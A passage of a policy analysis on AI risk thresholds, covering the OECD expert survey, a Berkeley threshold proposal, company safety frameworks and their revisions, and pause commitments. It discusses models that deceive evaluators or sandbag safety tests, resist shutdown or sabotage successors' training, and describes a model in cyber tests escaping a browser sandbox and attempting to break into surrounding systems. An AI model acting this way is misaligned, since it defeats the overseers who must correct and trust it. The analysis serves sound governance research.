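The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements, but had not named any. The ministers named several relevant ones, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, but these put duties on states, and none specifies how much an AI model may help someone who wants a weapon. A company could therefore align with all of them and still choose almost any threshold. Shared thresholds would have made the commitment to align more demanding, because a company with a laxer limit would have had to explain the difference.

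### What the OECD's experts wanted

The OECD did the most systematic work on thresholds between the two summits. Its public consultation opened in late July 2024, was extended to 1 October, and drew only 45 participants. It asked six open questions, including what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold.

The OECD also worked with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford to survey experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both exercises. The survey team invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

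| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. | 1.54 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set them. | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should both set them. | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them. | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually. | −1.03 |
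| Companies alone should set them. | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues gave an example of how governments and companies could both set thresholds, with governments setting the outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds. This is fairly close to the Seoul plan. The experts on average neither supported nor opposed the idea, though an average near zero can also result from divided opinions.

The experts favored a structure close to that of British safety law, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which companies need do nothing more (0.91), and the rule of "as low as reasonably practicable" in between (0.90). They were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. But they thought a company should pause if its model passes a capability threshold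 and the company cannot mitigate the danger adequately (0.83).

People from the private sector were less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, giving the idea an average of 0.50 compared with 1.33 among everyone else. On average, they were also slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which Koessler and colleagues had proposed and everyone else supported (0.70).

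The survey could not have produced the proposals that ministers wanted, because its questions were about how to set thresholds, not where to set them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. One participant in the consultation objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". When the results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate.

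### What Paris adopted

France hosted the next summit, called the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a move away from safety and towards the adoption of AI. A few days before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the summit statement and reported that it contained no thresholds and no plan to develop them later.

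The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) also does not mention thresholds or the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Twenty-one of the 27 countries that had made the plan in Seoul signed the statement.

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. Britain's government said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. A shared threshold for help with biological weapons would have been a good answer to both complaints, but Britain had also promised to work on one and had no agreed proposal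 to offer.

None of the governments seems to have explained publicly why the plan lapsed. Transformer attributed the statement's neglect of catastrophic risks to the organisers, and noted that the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* blamed the race between the United States and China. The technical work was also unfinished. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds at the summit, with participants from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the workshop lists open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

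The 27 governments do not appear to have published a shared threshold since. When the OECD revised its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code in May 2026, it still asked each organisation to explain its own thresholds. Some legislators have put thresholds into law, but only for their own jurisdictions.

### The Berkeley proposal

In the month of the Paris summit, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a more specific proposal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommended thresholds in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and job losses. The researchers wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a company would have to act when a model substantially increased a danger, before the increase became severe. The Seoul commitments always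 let a company count its safeguards, but the researchers thought some thresholds should ignore safeguards because users can get round nearly all of them.

#### Help with weapons

Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons relies on uplift studies. In these studies, one group of people plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, and another uses the internet and the model. Experts then grade the plans. The model poses an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

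- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another quality of the plan by at least 25 points out of 100.
- On other measures, it takes a novice at least halfway to the level of an expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which measure the testers choose. Suppose novices score 30 out of 100 with the internet and 50 with the model, while experts score 60. If the scores measure the accuracy of the plans, the model is below the threshold, because it adds only 20 points. If they measure something the testers compare with expert performance, the model is over the threshold, because it closes two-thirds of the gap between novices and experts.

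A study may also have too few participants to show whether the gain reaches the threshold. If the testers find a gain of 20 points but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28, a range that includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend that they repeat the study with more people.

The figure of 25 matches a warning level that Anthropic had already used and called its yellow line. Anthropic's red line was higher, at the point where a non-expert reaches the level of an expert. The Berkeley researchers were therefore stricter than Anthropic, although their benchmark came from a company.

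The threshold is also much less strict than the limits in older industries. Suppose one group a year attempts a biological attack, and a model raises its chance of success by 24 percentage points. The model is below the threshold, but it adds almost 1 in 4 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a good written plan is much less dangerous than a working weapon. Still, a threshold that looks cautious beside company policies can allow a great deal of risk.

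#### Deceiving the testers

The second threshold concerns a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. Every threshold that relies on testing is vulnerable to this. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a biology test and then help a terrorist after its release.

Raman and colleagues were confident that no model should cross this threshold, but they did not think anyone could yet detect such deception reliably. They therefore proposed measuring instead whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model that guesses will be right half the time. If a model is right at least 60% of the time, they said, its developer should stop scaling it up and treat the risk as intolerable, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, meaning it reliably acts as its developers intend.

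They were much less confident in the 60% figure. On a test of 100 questions, a model that guesses at random would score 60 or more about 3% of the time, so a short test would produce some false alarms. A more serious problem, which they acknowledged, is that a deceptive model could answer at random on purpose and score about 50% however much it understood.

These two thresholds closely match the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul, and they are specific enough to debate. Most of the others are vaguer. For instance, a model would cross the threshold for economic disruption if it could displace a substantial number of jobs and, without adequate measures such as a basic income, leave large groups with no means to live. A developer cannot test for that because it depends on what governments do. For misinformation, the researchers gave a sample threshold but left the percentages as x and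 y.

### Who should set the thresholds?

The main argument for having governments set thresholds is that the public bears most of the harm, which is why Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to set them. Raman and colleagues add that countries differ in how much harm they can bear, because infrastructure damage that a rich country could recover from might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. A company in California is in no position to decide how much risk both should accept. But these differences also make it harder for governments to agree on a single threshold, and a model released online is available in countries regardless of how cautious they are.

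Common thresholds would also make companies easier to compare. If one company measures the accuracy of attack plans and another estimates deaths, an outsider cannot easily tell which accepts more risk. A company might find it easier to halt if it knew a rival with a similar model would have to halt too. Beth Barnes of METR, the organisation that had originally proposed company policies, told reporters in Seoul that it was "vital to get international agreement" on red lines.

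Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts thought that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. However, only 7.9% of the sample came from industry, according to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024).

One argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they know their models best and employ many of the people who can test them. Another is that they can act quickly. By the Paris summit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published thresholds, while the 27 governments had published none. Measurement is also poor, so a threshold may be badly chosen, and a company can correct it much faster than dozens of governments can renegotiate an agreement.

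These are good reasons to let companies work out which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards help, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger other people should accept. That decision is a value judgement, as participants in the Paris workshop acknowledged, and knowing how a model works doesn't give a company special authority to make it. A regulator could set a limit on risk and let companies choose how to stay below it, so that they could adopt better safeguards as they invent them. The regulator would still have to check the companies' estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it might need to make its own, which takes expertise that many governments lack.

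Poor measurement is a problem for company and government thresholds alike, since both rely on much the same tests. A government can also start setting thresholds without a precise method, as British ministers showed at Canvey Island.

The Seoul plan divided the work between governments and companies almost the wrong way round. Governments took on the more technical question of when a model's abilities make it dangerous. They can contribute intelligence about potential attackers, but they depend on companies for much of the rest. The plan left companies to decide how much of the danger is tolerable, although the public has the strongest claim to a say in that decision.

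## The thresholds companies wrote for themselves

The companies that signed in Seoul had until the Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds. In March, METR compared the twelve frameworks it had identified. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from later signatories, the coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

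Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they only had to revise them. Several other companies finished theirs just in time. Meta published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened, and Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft published theirs the same month.

xAI had only a draft. The version METR compared is dated 20 February and describes thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. xAI finished the framework in August 2025, but by then it had got only as far as describing procedures that it "may utilize".

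IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the commitments, but METR mentions them in a footnote and does not count them. METR lists nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu or the two remaining late signatories. Its December 2025 list has the same twelve companies as its list from nine months earlier.

### What METR counted

METR checked each framework for a set of common elements, and the table gives its counts for those most relevant to the Seoul promise. "Full elicitation" means trying to bring out everything a model can do, because an incomplete test can make a dangerous model look safe.

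| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
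| How the company will revise the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Only six of the twenty signatories had thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All twelve companies with frameworks had explained how they would change those frameworks.

Cohere's framework does not fit the commitments well. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, mostly from the point of view of Cohere's business customers. These are real harms, but they are not the "severe risks" that the Seoul text was about.

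METR counted whether an element was present, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. Amazon, for example, gets credit for its thresholds, although it says that if a model crosses one, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". The December count also predates Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause pledge.

### Abilities, outcomes and test scores

Companies used the term "capability threshold" for very different kinds of limits. The two most detailed documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. METR's December comparison quotes the 2025 versions of the policies from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

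OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background that enables them to create known threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what those people could have done with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline at that year is a good choice because the threshold does not rise each time a rival releases a stronger model. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human help.

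Anthropic's lower threshold is similar. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For the upper threshold, Anthropic imagines a team that wants to build a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The team has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, but without a model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. The baseline for this threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

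G42 names two capabilities to monitor, one in biology and one in cyberattacks. Its general definition covers a model whose capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which is broad because a good textbook could also do this. A more specific passage describes a model that enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. Neither passage contains a number, so a tester would have to decide how much of the work a model must do to meet the definition.

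Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the harm that would follow. A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so this is the closest of the six to a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. But Google DeepMind did not give a figure for "severe scale". If, to use invented numbers, a model added 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the attack would be severe, but the added expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether that is "at severe scale".

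Meta also starts from outcomes. It lists catastrophes, identifies threat scenarios that could cause them, and asks whether a model would let someone carry one out. In one scenario, small cells of people with low or moderate skill can consistently perform complex biological work in a laboratory. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and Meta will stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk. On a literal reading, a model that offers the same help as a competitor's does not uniquely enable anything, so Meta's threshold, unlike OpenAI's, could change as competitors' models improve.

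xAI relied on test scores. Under its August 2025 framework, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The system also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the same questions can check these scores, so they are easily the most assessable of the six companies' thresholds.

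xAI's thresholds are the least directly tied to harm. They measure how often a model refuses, not how dangerous its answers would be, so xAI could make a model much more capable in biology without coming any closer to its limit. Allowing 1 answer in 20 is also generous to an attacker who can keep trying. At a 5% chance per attempt, about half of the people who tried fourteen times would get an answer.

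| Company | Kind of threshold | Evidence of a breach | Who decides | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability, and the pace of AI progress | Tests and other evidence, weighed in a published Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger protections and a case for safety, with delay in some circumstances |
| OpenAI | Capability, at two levels | Automated tests and deeper studies by experts | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
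| Google DeepMind | Capability, defined by expected harm | Tests that give early warning | Internal councils | Mitigations, which a council reviews before release |
| Meta | Outcome | Tests of whether a model enables a listed threat scenario | A leadership team | High: no release. Critical: a halt if mitigation fails |
| xAI | Benchmark score | The score itself | Staff whom xAI makes responsible for each risk | No deployment until the scores are within the limits |
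| G42 | Capability, broadly worded | Tests for the listed abilities | An internal governance board | Stronger safeguards, and a halt if they fall short |

No outsider makes the decision in any of the six, but Anthropic and OpenAI have bodies above the people who do. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees its leaders' decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

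#### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Some of the most precise wording concerns models that accelerate AI research. Anthropic set its threshold at double the previous pace of progress, or two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled pace. The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to AI doing the research, and progress must seem likely to speed up further. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

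OpenAI set its Critical threshold much higher. A model crosses it by producing a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also cross the threshold.

A company whose models tripled the pace of progress would therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's. But crossing OpenAI's threshold has a stronger consequence: OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and publish a report that outsiders have reviewed. It is hard to say which company has the stricter policy without deciding whether responding earlier matters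 more than requiring a halt.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was critical

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any category.

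A model reaches this threshold under the framework if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then watched Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped from the browser to run commands on the host computer, and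 it gave an ordinary user account complete control of the operating system.

This case shows how a company can assess a threshold written in words. A benchmark alone would have been weak evidence, because a perfect score may come from memorized answers. The expert tests came much closer to what the threshold describes, but they covered fewer systems than the "many" it specifies, and OpenAI chose the cautious reading.

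OpenAI concluded in the same document that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, a judgment on which the framework gave much less guidance. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model. It also made no attempt to break into surrounding systems in a test where the earlier model, without its usual safeguards, had tried to in 56% of cases. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity and limited who could use the most advanced abilities. These are large improvements, but the framework only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell from that phrase whether a 91.5% refusal rate was enough, or whether 80% would have been.

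### Where "intolerable" became "needs more safeguards"

Seoul's thresholds marked risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The companies' own thresholds mainly marked when mitigations were needed. METR describes their capability thresholds as levels that would pose severe risk "and require new mitigations". Google DeepMind defined its critical levels by the risk "absent mitigation measures". Anthropic's 2025 policy, now replaced, used thresholds to determine "when we need to upgrade our protections".

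The Seoul drafters allowed capability thresholds, so the companies did not break their word by writing them. But the companies also needed a standard for judging whether their safeguards were good enough, and for that they mostly used words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently". METR noted in its March comparison that there was "no consensus or clear framework" for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

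OpenAI and Meta kept more of the original idea than most companies did. Their top thresholds lead directly to a halt, but OpenAI can resume once it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, and Meta stops only if mitigation fails.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit. In its Risk Reports, it estimates the risk that remains after mitigation and explains whether the benefits justify it. This is more informative than a statement that a model is safe, and the company has promised to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But a limit on intolerable risk, like the upper limit set by Britain's workplace regulator, is supposed to hold whatever the benefits, and Anthropic's policy has no such limit.

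Anthropic's definition of catastrophe has also changed. In 2023, it began at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 policy refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figure. It is unclear whether an attack that killed 5,000 people, which would have met the 2023 definition, would meet the new one.

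### The frameworks against the Seoul text

Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to set risk thresholds and halt if they could not keep risks below them. They were also to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take outside input.

OpenAI's explanation is the most systematic. It tracks an ability closely and sets thresholds for it only if the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, the harm would be new compared with what people could do in 2021, the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair, and OpenAI can measure the ability. A threshold that nobody can test is of little use, but the last condition leaves some of the worst dangers without one. In the 2025 version, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown is only a "research category", as is its tendency to do badly on safety tests on purpose. OpenAI had rated model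 autonomy, including self-replication, in its 2023 framework. Ministers meeting in Seoul had singled out evading human oversight as one of two dangers.

Other companies dealt with that danger differently. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework has a set of critical capability levels for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on them heavily, give them access to sensitive assets and trust them to work alone. It expects models to be in this position first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

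Meta and OpenAI gave the best examples of what they want to prevent. Meta's threat scenarios specify who the attackers are and what they would be able to do. OpenAI described the harm behind each threshold. For instance, it set its Critical threshold in biology because a new pathogen could kill millions of people. Neither company explained why it set its thresholds at those levels of ability rather than somewhat lower ones.

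Outside input is the least developed part of the frameworks. OpenAI takes feedback from academics, independent experts, the US government and others "where appropriate", much as the Seoul text allowed. Anthropic has more formal arrangements. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company may see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish criticisms of it, but cannot change the company's decision. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review. A review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge the report themselves.

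Companies also chose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best models of 2023. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a pathogen with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with the AI of 2023 and an 8% chance with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance relative to 2021 and raises it by 60% relative to 2023. A company could honestly call the increase significant if it used the 2021 baseline and modest if it used the 2023 one.

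### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed grades in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

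The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The team calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a lot by borrowing from one another, but they would still miss nearly half the marks. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks they had not thought of.

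These scores are much lower than those of 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic 82%, mostly because the two teams used different standards. The 2023 team used the British government's list of good practices, while the 2025 team used the standards of older, stricter industries. A company could keep every Seoul commitment and still score poorly on the newer test, since the Seoul text does not require a numerical risk tolerance. The low scores are better evidence that AI is far from ordinary safety engineering than that companies broke their promises.

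The finding about pauses is harder to excuse, because the pledge included a stopping rule. The graders and METR asked different questions, which is why the finding seems to conflict with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. METR gave credit for any stated condition. The graders looked for the capability at which the company would stop, which a condition such as "if our safeguards are inadequate" does not specify.

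### Vague lines that keep moving

The main criticism of the companies' thresholds is that most are qualitative and the companies can change them. A company can usually argue that a model has not crossed a vague threshold, and if that becomes difficult, the company can rewrite the threshold.

Companies answer that nobody knows how to measure these risks precisely yet. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess frontier risk. Anthropic, which has the longest experience to draw on, started with precise rules, including tests every three months and a safety margin of six times the computing power. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests and the margin with more general requirements, saying the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the right margin confidently.

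Anthropic published a review of its own compliance at the same time. One round of tests had been three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the six-fold margin, because they did not know how to do so with confidence. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

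That account is believable, and a company that hid its lapses would deserve less trust. But it also shows why critics worry, since the company found that it had not fully met a rule, decided that the rule was at fault, and relaxed it.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it applied that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unguarded help, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument may well be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no finished model depended on it.

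#### One threshold through four revisions

Anthropic added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. By February 2026, it found that confidently ruling out the lower level for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was becoming very difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution.

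Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the wording with a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that the test was ambiguous, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays the same. Suppose AI abilities had been improving by 10 points a year, but the easy gains are gone, so they would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. With that help, they still improve by 10. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the aim was to catch runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),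 published in August, lists the change along with a new wording of the threshold for novel weapons.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that it observes or expects, and the filing was based on future models and the overall rate of progress.

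Anthropic rewrote the threshold four times in 21 months, but what it did next is evidence that it wasn't only trying to avoid crossing it. It could have rewritten the threshold a fifth time. Instead, it announced the crossing based on a forecast, before any one model had clearly met the definition. But outsiders had no firm basis for predicting that announcement, and they would have had none for objecting if Anthropic had waited another six months.

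In August 2026, after the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it too was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The new version might well be stricter, because OpenAI had just learned that one of its models could break into another company's systems during a test, but the company began the rewrite just when its highest threshold first mattered.

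Companies clearly need to revise their thresholds. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for much stronger protections, but the company later concluded that a model at that level did not need them. Keeping that threshold would have wasted effort on the wrong danger. Some revisions have also added constraints, such as a 2025 threshold for models that help state weapons programmes. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic has done in unusual detail.

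A company that changes its own threshold also benefits from the change. It could reduce this conflict of interest and still be free to revise its rules, for example by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not started training, or by publishing a draft for comment first, as Britain's workplace regulator did with its own limits. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

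## What happened to the promise to halt

As of December 2026, there is no clear public case of a company abandoning a model in development because its risks had reached a threshold. Companies have added safeguards when models came close to a threshold, and OpenAI has cancelled a release after poor results in safety tests. Several companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful, and Anthropic, the first to promise a pause, has dropped that promise.

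### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements in an area of risk if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The reason is that a filter on one company's model protects few people if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

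Google DeepMind's clause, from February 2025, is looser. The company presented some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold has a similar effect, because a model that offers the same help as a competitor's does not "uniquely enable" an attack.

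Anthropic's policy had an exception from the start, which the company later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version of the policy, the company could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government. This clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

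Paragraph IV of the Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, so whether these clauses are consistent with it depends on how a company measures risk. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model leads to a mass-casualty event, and that without safeguards the chance would be 1 in 1,000. A rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, so the chance of such an event is already about 1 in 1,000. If the company now removes its own safeguards, it adds almost no risk, because attackers could already use the rival's model. The company is therefore within its limit if it counts only the risk it adds. But if it counts all the risk from its own model, and half of the attackers choose that model, the chance is 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

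The Seoul text allows either measure if the company chooses it in advance. OpenAI's clause is defensible if the company measures added risk, because OpenAI may use the clause only if the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. But OpenAI would then be using two baselines. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and would compare it with a careless rival's latest model to decide how well to protect it. The promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little, because a company could keep it by blocking a tenth of dangerous requests if the rival blocks none.

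Google DeepMind's clause is harder to reconcile with paragraph IV. It allowed the company to decline to adopt a protocol because others had not adopted it, without first showing that the risk would stay below a threshold.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change under its clause, so nobody outside the company knows how strictly it would apply the conditions.

### How Anthropic dropped the pause

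Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic, in earlier versions of its policy, publicly promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

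Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take on its own from those it thinks every leading developer should take. It hopes to promote the latter by example and by lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following" those measures on its own.

| Ability or use of the model | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
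| Help with novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Opportunities for sabotage by the model | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
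| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Pursue security research, log AI development, test models and safeguards, and publish reviewed reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

For novel weapons, the stronger security would be roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protecting a model's weights against theft by a state. Anthropic had previously committed to such security itself. It now recommends that the industry adopt it, but promises only its own existing level of security.

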